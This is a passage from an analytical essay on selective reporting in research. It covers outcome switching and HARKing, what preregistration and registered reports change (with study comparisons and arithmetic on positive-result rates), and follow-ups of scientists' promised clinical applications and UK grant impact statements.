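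It deserves less if she searched through 20 theories to find one that matched. In a large enough literature, she could probably have found a theory that predicted the opposite result, and she would have cited that one if the result had gone the other way. So the harm from even the most innocent kind of HARKing depends on how many other hypotheses she could have used, which the paper won't report.

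Building a hypothesis from the results is riskier, because a hypothesis made to fit the data can't fail on the same data. A reader can still judge it on its merits, as researchers do in fields such as geology, where they can't rerun the past. But a new experiment would be a much better test, and a reader who thinks the researchers predicted the results has less reason to ask for one.

The third practice is the hardest to defend, and it is the one that both O'Boyle and colleagues and Kepes and colleagues found. If the dropped hypothesis was unrelated to the paper's argument, readers lose little. If it came from the same theory as the hypotheses that succeeded, readers are missing evidence against the theory and, like readers of a trial with unreported outcomes, can't correct for the number of tests.

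Rubin's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat every change of hypothesis as misconduct, but a much weaker reason for not disclosing the change, since a researcher who later thinks of a better hypothesis loses very little by reporting when that happened.

### Papers compared with their preregistrations

During the 2010s, a growing number of social scientists voluntarily preregistered their studies. These preregistrations gave auditors the kind of record they already had for medical trials, often including the hypotheses and planned analyses. Those who did so were presumably more committed to transparency than most of their colleagues.

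The journal *Psychological Science* awarded a badge to preregistered papers. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked all the papers that had earned one between February 2015 and November 2017, and shared their findings with the papers' authors for comment. Of the 27 preregistered studies, only two followed their plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed some, and nine disclosed none.

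Most of these deviations concerned the sample size, the rules for excluding participants, or the statistical analysis, rather than the choice of outcomes. Some do little harm, such as recruiting 204 people instead of a planned 200, but recruiting until p falls below 0.05 is more serious. We should therefore not read "25 of 27" as the share of misleading papers. The disclosure figures are more worrying, because these authors displayed a badge advertising their plan and could easily have listed what they had changed.

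A larger study, *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker et al., 2023), compared the hypotheses in 459 preregistrations with those in the articles that followed. Of the studies, 52% omitted at least one preregistered hypothesis, 57% added at least one, and 18% changed the direction of one. Hardly any moved a hypothesis from primary to secondary, and none did the reverse, probably because psychologists rarely rank their hypotheses.

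Van den Akker and colleagues expected added and changed hypotheses to be significant more often than the rest, but did not find enough evidence that they were. They had too few results to tell for omitted hypotheses, as also happens in medicine. In the dissertation studies, by contrast, the changes clearly favoured significant results. Psychologists who preregister may be more honest, or they may be careless when copying hypotheses into the article. It can also be difficult to decide what counts as a hypothesis. If a preregistration predicts that "mood and stress will affect memory", one coder might count one hypothesis and another two, and an article that treats mood and stress separately could appear to have added a hypothesis.

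Papers in economics and political science also depart from their plans, although these plans are often longer and more technical, which might be expected to leave less room for changes. George Ofosu and Daniel Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans: An Early Stocktaking*, examined 195 plans registered from 2011 to 2016 and compared 93 of them with the resulting papers. More than a third of the papers did not report all of their preregistered primary hypotheses. Eighteen percent tested new hypotheses, and 82% of those did not mention that the hypotheses were new.

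Page limits are a more plausible excuse for omitting results here, since some of these plans contain dozens of hypotheses. But the plans are already public, so researchers could have pointed readers to them and put the missing results in an appendix. Page limits also don't explain why researchers added hypotheses without labelling them, since a label takes only about five words.

Preregistration has made these departures visible. Ofosu and Posner could count the missing hypotheses because researchers had published their plans. Without a plan, there would have been nothing to compare the papers with. The comparison can't show whether the researchers would have done worse without a plan, but it does show that people who choose to write down their intentions still often depart from them, usually without telling the reader.

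### A retracted paper on rigour

If a commitment to rigour were enough to prevent this, leaders of the movement for better research practices should avoid it. In November 2023, several of them and their colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The team included Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, whose registry many psychologists use, and Leif Nelson, who had co-written an influential 2011 paper on how flexible analysis produces false positives.

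*High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) described a project in which four laboratories each ran pilot studies and chose four new effects to test properly, 16 in total. All four laboratories then tried to replicate every effect, using large samples and preregistered experiments. The replications gave a significant result in the expected direction 86% of the time, compared with an average of about 50% in earlier replication projects. The paper concluded that the high rate justified confidence in practices such as preregistration and large samples. It also said that the analyses for the project as a whole had been preregistered.

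The researchers had not preregistered the most important analyses. The project began as a study of the "decline effect", the apparent tendency of scientific findings to shrink as researchers repeat them. Jonathan Schooler, one of the senior authors, had been interested in this effect for years. The researchers originally planned to measure whether effects got weaker over a series of replications. The published paper's title and abstract were instead about how often the effects replicated, and the abstract did not mention decline.

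Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer (2024) criticized the paper in *Claims About Scientific Rigour Require Rigour*. They had looked for a preregistration of its central analysis and found that none existed. Preregistration matters here because researchers can reasonably measure replication in several ways. They can ask whether the new result is significant, whether the new effect is about as large as the old one, or whether the difference between the two is larger than chance would produce. Without preregistration, they can see the data first and then choose the measure that gives the most impressive result.

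They also objected that the project could not support its conclusion even if all the numbers were right. It had no comparison group of laboratories that skipped the rigorous practices, so nobody could tell whether those practices had caused the high replication rate. The laboratories might simply have chosen effects that were easy to replicate, since they had run pilot studies before deciding which ones to include.

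The first objection describes a fairly pure case of outcome switching. The authors promoted a measure to main test and told readers that their plan had named it as such, when it had not. The second objection would apply even if they had preregistered everything in the paper.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, the editors upheld concerns that the authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported the data and analyses incompletely. All the authors agreed to the retraction because the statement about preregistration was wrong. They described that error as unintentional and disagreed with the other concerns. The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

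An honest mistake is quite believable. The 16 individual experiments were preregistered, and in a project that lasted years and had 17 authors, one person could easily write that "everything" was preregistered while the others assumed somebody had checked. These authors also had more to lose than almost anyone from being caught in a false claim.

The authors' best defence is that they had probably found a better question. Whether careful research replicates matters to every social scientist, while the decline effect is a curiosity by comparison. They could have declared the change by writing that they designed the project to study decline, became more interested in the replication rate, and chose how to measure it after seeing the data. That would have made the paper less exciting, because its main claim was that planning ahead works.

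As with Study 329, we can't infer a rate from one famous case. But this case shows that the problem can occur even among researchers who know about it, teach others about it and sincerely want to fix it. The journal's reviewers missed the error before publication. Bak-Coleman and Devezer found it by searching the project's dated records for the analysis that, according to the paper, was there.

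## What registration and registered reports change

The retracted paper on rigour had no comparison group, so its authors could not show that preregistration had raised their replication rate. Other researchers have compared studies with and without an advance commitment, and their findings depend a good deal on how firm the commitment was.

A registry entry is the weakest form of registration. It names the outcomes, often in general terms, and usually nobody checks the finished paper against it. A pre-analysis plan leaves researchers fewer choices when the data arrive. In both cases the journal has made no commitment and can still reject a null result, whereas a registered report binds both the journal and the researchers.

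Most of the comparisons measure the share of studies with positive results. If researchers have been switching outcomes or leaving failures unpublished, a firm commitment should lower that share. But the measure is crude, because researchers who test hopeless ideas will also get few positive results.

### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them, at more than $500,000 a year each in direct costs. The paper splits the trials at the year 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened.

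| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration stopped investigators from picking the most successful outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to present that measure as the main one, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials, which is close to the earlier rate. In seven of the 30 earlier papers, the investigators had not clearly identified a primary outcome.

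Kaplan and Irvin also checked several other explanations. The later drugs were not tested against stronger alternatives, since about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. Unpublished failures from the earlier period are an unlikely cause, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. A shortage of good new drugs also seemed unlikely, because nearly all the treatments had been through earlier studies. But Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which would leave less room for a new treatment to improve outcomes. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running its trials.

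The trials' start dates weaken the case for registration. According to Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. The investigators registered these trials before publishing them but after starting them, in two cases at least eight years after. Registering late could still discourage investigators from switching outcomes when they wrote the paper, but they had not committed to those outcomes before the data began to come in.

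The later trials also tended to use outcomes that are harder to improve. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials used deaths or events such as heart attacks. This explains only part of the fall in successes, because even among trials that used deaths or events, the share with a significant benefit dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

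Null results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and only 33 (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, the 57% before 2000 looks unusually high and the 8% afterwards looks low.

Kaplan and Irvin accept that their design can't establish a cause. The investigators registered every later trial and none of the earlier ones, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of whatever else changed around 2000. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) mention another medical comparison that found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, and two that found larger treatment effects in the unregistered ones.

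### Where registration alone made no difference

In psychology, the closest test of ordinary preregistration found no effect on the share of positive results. Wiseman and Watt describe this test, a 2023 comparison of studies that had earned a badge or prize for preregistration with similar studies that had not. About 68% of the findings were positive in each group.

The researchers paired each of 193 preregistered studies with an unregistered paper from the same year that cited much of the same literature. They left out registered reports, so the result applies only to plans that authors posted themselves. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. Larger samples make true effects easier to detect, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

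The counting method might have hidden a difference. For preregistered studies, the researchers counted the results for the registered hypotheses. For unregistered papers, which have no such list, they counted almost every test in the results section, including minor ones for which the authors may not have hoped for a positive result. This probably lowered the unregistered papers' success rate. The comparison is therefore fairly weak evidence that preregistration does nothing, but it does not support the claim that a preregistration badge makes positive results less common.

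Economists have looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below the significance threshold. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of the 314 articles, 83 were preregistered.

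The main method, a caliper test, uses only results close to the significance threshold, a test statistic of 1.96 (p = 0.05). Without p-hacking or selective publication, about as many results should fall just below 1.96 as just above it, so a surplus just above it suggests one or both. The share of these borderline results that were significant was only 2 percentage points lower in the preregistered trials than in the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.449).

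A second method estimated that, among preregistered trials, significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones. The figure for other trials was 1.67. Registration alone made no measurable difference on either test.

Brodeur and colleagues found a possible reason in the registry entries. Economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, and some described their outcomes as loosely as "female empowerment" or "business practices". About a third of the estimates in the preregistered articles used outcomes that were not in the registry entry. In eight articles, none of the main estimates did. The American Economic Association's journals have required authors to register field experiments since January 2018, but many registered only after the trial had ended. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its authors registered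 it before the end date, and only 29 articles would have qualified if registration had to come before the start.

In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, sports scientists Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) checked 2,006 articles published in 2024. Of the preregistered studies with a hypothesis, 45.5% fully supported it, compared with 56.7% of the others. They called the effect negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of effect size, was only 0.07. But the gap was 11 percentage points, and when they chose their sample size they had treated a gap of about 10 points as practically meaningful. Clear failures to support the hypothesis were also about twice as common among preregistered studies (28% against 15%).

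In 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, the registration contained either no hypothesis or a different one from the paper's. Some authors had presumably used clinical trial registries, which don't require a hypothesis. The difference in success rates could mean that preregistration restrained researchers somewhat, or that researchers who preregister differ from those who don't.

### What a detailed plan adds

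Brodeur and colleagues compared the 44 preregistered economics articles that had a pre-analysis plan with the 39 that did not. The share of borderline results on the significant side of the 5% threshold was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with a plan. A significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a nonsignificant one in trials with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely in trials with only a registry entry.

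This fits the idea that researchers have less room to adjust their tests when they fix them in advance. But there was no difference at the 10% threshold, and when Brodeur and colleagues added the unregistered trials back to the comparison, trials with a plan did no better on the caliper test than unregistered ones. The plans may have helped, or the economists who registered without a plan may have been an unusually bad group to compare against. The publication estimate is slightly stronger evidence for the plans, since the 1.38 for trials with a plan is also below the 1.67 for unregistered trials.

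Brodeur and colleagues' plan for their own study did not include this comparison. They added it at colleagues' suggestion and told readers to treat it as exploratory, which is the kind of declared change this field is supposed to encourage. They also warn that compulsory plans might not have the same effect. Economists who now choose to write a plan may take it seriously, but if journals required one, many might do the minimum.

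### How a registered report works

A registered report goes through peer review twice. At stage 1, before collecting data, the authors submit their research question and proposed method. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, explains that the reviewers judge whether the question is important and the method is good enough to answer it. They can ask for changes while the authors can still make them. If the reviewers and editor are satisfied, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish the finished paper whatever the results, provided the authors carry out and report the study competently.

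The authors then run the study, add the results and a discussion, and submit the paper again at stage 2. The reviewers check whether the authors kept to the plan, distinguished planned from unplanned analyses, and interpreted the findings accurately. They cannot reject the paper because the result is null or uninteresting. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, adds that authors can make only minor changes to the plan after stage 1, and only with the editor's approval. Authors can still add exploratory analyses. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

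If the migraine team had taken this route, a stage 1 reviewer might have pointed out that the trial was too small to detect a difference of half a day a month, and the team could have recruited more patients. Once the journal had accepted the plan, the team would have had little to gain by switching the primary outcome to pain per attack, because the journal would publish the null result on migraine days anyway. Stage 2 reviewers could also have objected to spin in the conclusion. Editors who tried to remove spin from finished abstracts had no measurable success, but authors may have less reason to resist when the journal has already agreed to publish their paper.

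Researchers who publish registered reports still have some incentive to favor positive results, because these can attract more attention. O'Mahony's doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), found that papers with more positive findings had more citations, among both registered reports and ordinary articles.

### 44% against 96%

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard articles that tested hypotheses. According to the paper's preprint, the 71 were all the registered reports published in psychology by November 2018. For each article, the researchers recorded whether the authors had found support for the first hypothesis.

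The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the 152 standard articles and 44% of the 71 registered reports. Scheel and colleagues considered several explanations and concluded that registered reports had plausibly reduced publication bias, false positives or both.

O'Mahony's thesis covers a larger and broader group of 170 registered reports from psychology, health and related fields. She matched each one to two standard articles, and again the registered reports had fewer supported hypotheses and more unsupported ones. In a much smaller comparison of 12 registered reports and 12 standard articles, she found some signs of HARKing in the standard articles and none in the registered reports. This last finding needs replication, as she says, because the sample is so small.

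Parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic abilities, were early to try both registration and registered reports. From 1976 to 1992 the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran a forerunner of the registered report. In 2012 the University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit opened a registry with unusually close supervision. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, have asked for revisions to almost all of them, and don't let authors change or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt compared 100 hypotheses from this registry with 204 from unregistered studies in the same journals.

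The table shows the main comparisons. Its figures for the mixed groups and the early parapsychology reports come from Wiseman and Watt's summary of earlier work.

| Type of commitment | Field | Positive with it | Positive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge or prize for preregistration | Psychology | 69% | 68% |
| Any preregistration | Sports science | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| Registered reports mixed with other preregistered studies | Psychology | 64% | 79% |
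| A second mixed group | Psychology | 48% | 66% |
| Registry with compulsory review | Parapsychology | 16% | 46.6% |
| Early form of registered report | Parapsychology | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Registered report | Psychology | 44% | 96% |

Some research teams counted positive results for the first or main hypothesis and others for every test, which helps explain why the rate for uncommitted psychology studies runs from 66% to 96%. It's safer to compare the two figures within a row than to compare rows. Even so, the gap within a row tends to be larger where somebody reviewed the plan before the study began. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries work only when they involve this kind of scrutiny. Watt helped set up the Edinburgh registry, so she has some stake in that conclusion.

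### What the percentages imply

A short calculation shows how strange the 96% is. Two things determine how many positive results honest researchers should get. One is the share of their hypotheses that are true. The other is the power of their studies, meaning the probability of a significant result when the hypothesis is true. False hypotheses will also produce a significant result 5% of the time. So:

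positive share = power × share of true hypotheses + 0.05 × share of false hypotheses

Suppose the registered reports had 90% power, which is high, and a 5% false positive rate. If t is the share of hypotheses that are true, then the 44% rate of positive results gives 0.44 = 0.90t + 0.05(1 − t), so t = 0.39/0.85, or about 46%. That seems believable for psychologists testing ideas they are unsure about.

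For the standard articles, the same calculation gives t = 0.91 / 0.85, or 107% true hypotheses, which is impossible. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 90% power would produce only 90% positive results.

| Power | Highest possible positive share | Share of true hypotheses if 44% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 46% |
| 80% | 80% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 87% |

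Bennett and colleagues make the same point about sports science, where an earlier study found that over 80% of papers supported their hypotheses. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, so at least a fifth of their studies should fail to support the hypothesis even if every hypothesis is true.

The 46% estimate is rough because the 44% comes from only 71 papers and could easily have been anywhere from about 32% to 55%. That range would put the share of true hypotheses between about a third and three fifths. The formula also assumes one test for each hypothesis, but Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, so a paper that tested one hypothesis in several ways had several chances to succeed. This makes 96% slightly easier to reach than the formula implies, though those extra chances are part of the problem.

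Selective publication at the rates in the older TESS data (62% for strong results, 21% for null ones) would explain only part of the gap between 44% and 96%. If psychologists started with 44 successes and 56 failures, they would publish about 27 successes and 12 failures, a success rate of 70%.

Suppose they could also choose among ten independent outcomes, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 40%. The success rate would then rise to 63% before publication and about 83% after. The remaining gap to 96% could come from dropped and rewritten hypotheses, or from counting partial successes. The inputs are borrowed from other settings, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that unpublished studies alone probably don't account for the 96%, and that selective reporting within published papers also raises the success rate.

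### Replications, risky ideas and careful authors

A rival explanation for the lower success rate is that registered reports include more replications, which often fail. According to *Registered Reports*, an early article on the subject, early supporters promoted the format partly because researchers had little incentive to repeat other people's studies.

Replications could explain the whole gap only if they made up almost all registered reports. Earlier replication projects succeeded about half the time. If half the registered reports were replications with that success rate, and the other half succeeded as often as standard articles, the overall figure would be 73%, well above 44%. This explanation also supports much of the criticism it is meant to rebut, because if half of published findings fail when somebody repeats the study carefully, the original 96% was too high.

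Another possibility is that researchers save the format for their riskiest ideas. A journal's promise to publish matters most to a researcher who expects to fail, while one who is confident of an exciting result may prefer to stay free to try a more prestigious journal. This probably lowers the success rate of registered reports, but it can't explain the 96% success rate of standard articles, which would be too high even if every hypothesis they tested were true.

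Parapsychology offers an unusual check on this explanation. If psychic abilities don't exist, all the hypotheses that depend on them are false, and one can't be riskier than another. About 5% should succeed in both groups. In fact 46.6% succeeded without registration and 16% with it, so something other than the choice of hypotheses must have produced the difference. (A reader who believes in psychic abilities won't find this argument persuasive.)

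The 16% is still about three times the rate expected by chance. Wiseman and Watt point out that registration doesn't prevent other flaws, such as poor randomization or participants picking up ordinary clues to the right answer. Eight of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry had not yet returned results and researchers had discontinued five, so some failures may also be missing.

The hardest explanation to dismiss is that researchers who volunteer to let reviewers criticise their plans may already be more careful and more willing to publish a failure. They might have reported the same null results in ordinary articles. The badge comparison offers some evidence against this, because authors who preregister for a badge presumably also care about rigour, yet their success rate was no lower than anyone else's. But posting a plan takes much less commitment than submitting it to reviewers,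 so the two groups may differ.

### What only an experiment could settle

None of these comparisons can show what the same researchers would have reported about the same question under a different format. O'Mahony and others matched papers by topic and year, which removes some differences between the groups but not unrecorded ones, such as how confident the authors were or how much they needed a publication. The arithmetic shows that the standard literature contains too many successes, but not how many would disappear if everybody had to write registered reports.

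The Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports, announced in 2021 that reviewers had rated them higher than comparable articles on several measures of quality. In *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, the center's research director, Tim Errington, cautioned that the team had not assigned papers to the format at random, so any conclusion about causes was less certain.

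The Center for Open Science has since designed an experiment that addresses self-selection. Researchers who want early access to the Global Flourishing Study, a large survey, normally choose between submitting a preregistration and a registered report. In *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports*, the center invites them to be randomly assigned to one instead. If the two groups then report different success rates, self-selection won't be a good explanation, because random assignment will have put similar kinds of researchers in both.

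This trial can measure what a registered report adds to a preregistration, but not the effect of preregistration itself, because every group will write one or the other. The volunteers will all have been willing to write either kind of plan, and they will all analyse the same survey. Laboratory scientists who write a plan reluctantly, because a funder requires it, might behave differently.

### Cost, discovery and weak theory

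Writing a good analysis plan takes time. Brodeur and colleagues note that economists often have many outcomes and many decisions to make about the data, and that the burden falls most heavily on junior researchers and others with little money for assistants. Field trials also go wrong in unforeseen ways, such as when too few people take up the programme, and a researcher who wrote a 40-page analysis plan may then wish she had spent the time on recruitment. These seem good reasons to keep plans short and to name one or two primary outcomes rather than dozens.

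A researcher who preregisters a plan can still pursue something unexpected, though critics also worry that a fixed plan discourages discovery. Registered reports explicitly allow such exploration. In either case, she must tell readers that she noticed the pattern afterwards. There is little sign that journals penalize preregistered papers. In the badge comparison, these papers spent about as long in review as the others and received slightly more citations, although they had appeared in better-known journals.

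A deeper objection is that preregistration doesn't fix a weak hypothesis. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, argues that open-science reforms have made psychology more transparent without changing how psychologists think. He cites a review in which only 15% of the articles in *Psychological Science* from 2009 to 2019 explicitly tested a prediction derived from a theory. A researcher can preregister the hypothesis that stress affects memory, recruit a thousand people and follow the plan perfectly. She can then claim success whether memory gets better or worse, and nobody will have learned much about why it changed.

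Haeffel is right that preregistration doesn't fix this, and the economists' registry entries show how easily a vague plan passes. The usual reply is that researchers need to know which predictions fail in order to improve their theories, and they can't find out while others hide failures or write them up as successes. Haeffel partly accepts this, suggesting that registered reports might help end psychology's "winning streak". At stage 1, a reviewer can ask which direction the effect on memory should take and what result would count against the theory. The journal then publishes the result even if the theory fails.

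Registered reports can't make anyone give up a theory after it fails, since researchers can always blame the sample or the questionnaire. The format also depends on reviewers who care about theory as well as sample size. So it seems to give weak theories more chances to fail but doesn't guarantee better ones.

Haeffel's own example of a failed prediction came from a published article, not a registry. During the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 30 prominent researchers in clinical psychology predicted a "substantial, sustained, and potentially severe" rise in mental illness. Two years into the pandemic, Haeffel compared their predictions with the evidence. Distress had risen in the early months, but most measures had returned to earlier levels by mid-2020, and official data from 21 countries showed no detectable increase in suicides between April and July of that year. He could make the comparison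 because the researchers had published their forecast and had used words like "substantial" and "sustained". Almost any outcome would have been consistent with their weaker claim that isolation "may" lead to more worry.

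## Promised applications of research, checked years later

Haeffel's clinical psychologists were predicting events in the world, but scientists more often predict how their own work will be used. A biologist who wrote in a 1981 abstract that her discovery could lead to a vaccine was making an impact claim, and twenty years later someone could check whether the vaccine existed.

### What happened to 101 promises

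Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, checked whether promised medical applications had led to trials or licences. They started with 25,190 articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic science journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. According to Lovell-Badge (2013), in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, a search for words such as "therapy", "vaccine" and "clinical" left 562 articles, and the team kept the 101 that clearly promised a new treatment or a way to prevent disease and involved technology that was still experimental. They followed these up to October 2002, about 19 to 23 years after publication.

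| Stage reached by October 2002 | Promises, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 |
| At least one positive randomized trial | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive clinical use | 1 |

The only large-scale success was ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure. Licences are better evidence of success than positive trials, because investigators can make a trial look positive by switching outcomes, and regulators are harder to persuade.

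Of these 101 promises, 74 had no published randomized trial, and only eight had been tested in a trial without a positive result. Patients gain nothing in either case, but the difference matters for judging the scientists, because an untested idea might have worked.

Industry involvement was the best predictor of whether anyone would test a finding in people. When a paper had an author who worked for a company, human testing followed about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies may simply have joined the most promising projects, so their involvement may not have caused the difference. But the choice of what to test doesn't always follow the evidence. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tried in animals, in which those that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage by about as much as those that didn't.

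Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, offers two explanations for the low success rate. Good discoveries may have stalled because nobody turned them into treatments, or the biologists' claims may have been premature because they were studying one or two pathways in diseases that involve dozens or hundreds of genes. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The forecast was wrong in both cases, since a promise of clinical use also assumes that somebody else will pay for the trials, a step in the theory of impact that the biologists didn't control.

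Such a count is also easy to misuse. William Crowley, who commented on the study the same year, divided the one widely used treatment by all 25,000 or so articles and got 0.004%. Animal rights campaigners then claimed that only 0.004% of animal experiments directly benefit human health. Lovell-Badge, writing for a group that defends animal research, rightly objects that nobody had followed up the other 25,089 articles, so we can't judge from a follow-up of promises how useful the rest of the research turned out to be.

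### Whether twenty years was long enough

Some of the promises were fulfilled after the follow-up ended. Lovell-Badge cites new rotavirus vaccines and eflornithine, which regulators later licensed for sleeping sickness. By his count, these raise the number of licensed treatments from five to seven. He could not look for others among the 74 promises without a trial because the paper gave no details of them.

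Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues studied timing again in a 2008 paper in *Science*, this time working backwards from treatments to their origins. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes the paper at length. They took 32 treatments that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed to be effective between 1990 and 2004, and looked up when somebody had first isolated, made or patented each one. The median lag from that first description to the earliest such study was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ranged from 14 to 44 years.

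The two studies measured time from different starting points, so the 24-year lag doesn't necessarily mean that the 2003 study's follow-up ended before half of the successes had arrived. The 24 years began when the substance was new, possibly decades before anyone promised a treatment, whereas the 2003 follow-up began with the promise. The lag was 44 years for treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted or found to be smaller, such as vitamin E for heart disease, and 17 years for the rest. In the 2003 study, a promise that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years rarely led to one afterwards.

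Even if the follow-up missed half of the eventual licences, the total would rise only from five to ten, and about nine in ten promises would still not have led to a licensed treatment.

*The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post on medical research, argues that the 2008 sample's citation rule favours drugs for common diseases. The sample left out bone marrow transplants and every important antibody used against cancer, and these treatments may have had quite different lags.

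### Higher success rates elsewhere

*Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies* (Lalu, Montroy and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar follow-up by Hackam and Redelmeier of highly cited animal studies. For *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (2021), Waters and Prasad searched for cancer articles from 1999 to 2009 that used words such as "breakthrough" or "groundbreaking", then checked which of the treatments doctors had adopted by June 2020.

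| Follow-up | Articles | Reached human trials | Approved or adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | 101 | 27% (randomized trials only) | 5% |
| Hackam and Redelmeier | 76 | 55% | 11% |
| Waters and Prasad | 88 | Not reported | 19% |

The later figures are higher partly because of how the researchers chose the articles. Hackam and Redelmeier required more than 500 citations, and a paper collects citations more easily if the treatment succeeds. Waters and Prasad accepted reviews and early human studies, some of which described treatments that were nearly finished. Doctors adopted five of the 17 successful treatments within a year of the article. One article on the cancer drug imatinib was more of an announcement than a forecast, because it appeared at about the time the FDA approved the drug for the tumour in question.

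Vague promises were also easier to count as fulfilled. Waters and Prasad counted a 2007 article on immunotherapy for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, as a success because doctors later adopted bevacizumab for the disease. In the same table, they count bevacizumab as fulfilling a promise about a different approach, cutting off a tumour's blood supply, which suggests that neither promise was very specific.

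Even when a promise was fulfilled, the benefit could be smaller than most patients would expect from a "breakthrough". The 17 successes represented only 12 separate approvals, because several articles had praised the same treatment. Five of the 12 had been shown to lengthen patients' lives, by a median of 2.8 months.

### What academics admit about their impact statements

Biologists in 1981 could choose whether to promise a treatment, but from 2009 Britain's research councils required almost all grant applicants to promise some benefit from their work. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants wrote a two-page plan called "Pathways to Impact" and a summary of up to 4,000 characters explaining who outside academia would benefit and how.

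Chubb and Watermeyer, in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, interviewed 50 academics in Britain and Australia about impact statements. They found that academics inflate the benefits of their work to win money, which they call "impact sensationalism". Social Science Space's *Think of Impact Statements As Maps, Not Short Stories* (2020) lists some of the interviewees' words, including "lies", "hoodwink", "game-playing" and "bull-dust". Other words on the list, such as "disconnected" and "narrowing", are complaints about the exercise, not admissions of dishonesty.

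Admissions like these are hard to get from trial investigators, who usually defend themselves after a critic has caught them. But we can't learn from interviews how many statements were false. An academic who calls the statements "lies" may be describing her own application, her colleagues' or the general mood in her department. The fifty people who agreed to talk may also feel more strongly about the subject than most. Nobody in the study compared a statement with what the project later achieved, so we don't know whether the inflated promises came true less often than the modest ones.

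We also can't tell how much the exaggeration misled anyone. If reviewers know that every applicant exaggerates, they may discount all the claims. That would protect the funder but hurt an honest applicant, because reviewers would discount the modest claim too.

An auditor can check whether a promised benefit arrived even if the applicant didn't believe the promise. But an insincere promise is less useful for detecting impact rationalization. To please reviewers, a team may write that its research will inform policy without expecting it to, and the dated statement then doesn't record what the team was trying to do. Trial registries rarely have this problem, since an investigator has little reason to register a primary outcome she doesn't care about.

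UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the councils, dropped the separate plan and summary from 1 March 2020. UKRI's *Pathways to Impact* bulletin says that the requirement had changed research culture, and that a separate section was no longer needed because impact was now a core part of the whole application. UKRI also wanted to reduce bureaucracy. A further reason, quoted in Science|Business, was that applicants should not have to "precisely forecast" the benefits of projects whose results are often unpredictable.

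Kieran Fenby-Hulse, writing in the research press, called UKRI's claim about culture "bold" and doubted that the statements had led to significant benefits that would not have happened anyway. Two years later, Research Professional News reported that UKRI was consulting on how applications should deal with impact.

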